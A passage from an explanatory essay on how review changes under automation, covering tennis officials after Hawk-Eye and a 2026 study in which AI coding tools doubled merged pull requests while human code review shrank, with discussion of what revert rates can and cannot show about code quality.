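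Tournament organisers might weigh the errors differently. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, the officials' change in behaviour makes review worth about 32 per cent more to the organiser. If an uncorrected "in" mistake is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected "out" mistake, the change makes review worth less.

Tournaments were not randomly assigned to use Hawk-Eye, and the data don't identify individual officials. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the gap between the two kinds of change shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for a shift is good, but its size is uncertain, and the records can't show whether embarrassment, learning or fear of an argument caused it.

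### When the output doubles

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, while most of them started using the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code.

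The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

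The number of substantive reviews rose even though the share of pull requests receiving one fell. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate there were about 310 at the end, and 21 per cent of 310 is 65, up from roughly 39. This was slightly more per reviewer than before. He and colleagues likewise found that the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals doubled. People seem to have kept up the amount of careful reviewing they did and let the rest through without it. On the same arithmetic, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

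This could be a good response to the reviewers' own costs. The target counted merged changes but not reviews, so time spent reviewing a colleague's code left an engineer less time to add to their own total. It could also be a good response to the company's costs if the automated reviewers caught most of the errors, since that would lower p for whatever remained. He and colleagues did not measure how many errors either kind of review caught, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

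Public projects also show less review of AI-written code, though AI is less clearly the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Under the benchmark, these developers' code should get more scrutiny, because they are presumably more likely to make mistakes, unless they were also making smaller and safer changes.

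Whether the lost reviews did any harm at the company depends on the quality of the code that was merged. He and colleagues found that the merge rate, the share of pull requests that enter the product, fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because a reviewer who approved everything unread would produce a rate of 100 per cent.

The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is more informative, and it fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. If weaker review had let in much more code that broke things immediately, both figures should have risen. He and colleagues reasonably take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

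Neither figure can show that quality held up. Engineers revert a change only after somebody has noticed a fault and traced it, and they may patch the fault instead. The measures also miss outages, undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to change later. Rapid growth in the number of changes can also hold the revert rate down, because reverts of older changes are divided by a larger current total. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written, and it may have labelled safe ones more often. It could estimate how many faults the missing reviews let through by having engineers closely read a random sample of the unreviewed changes.
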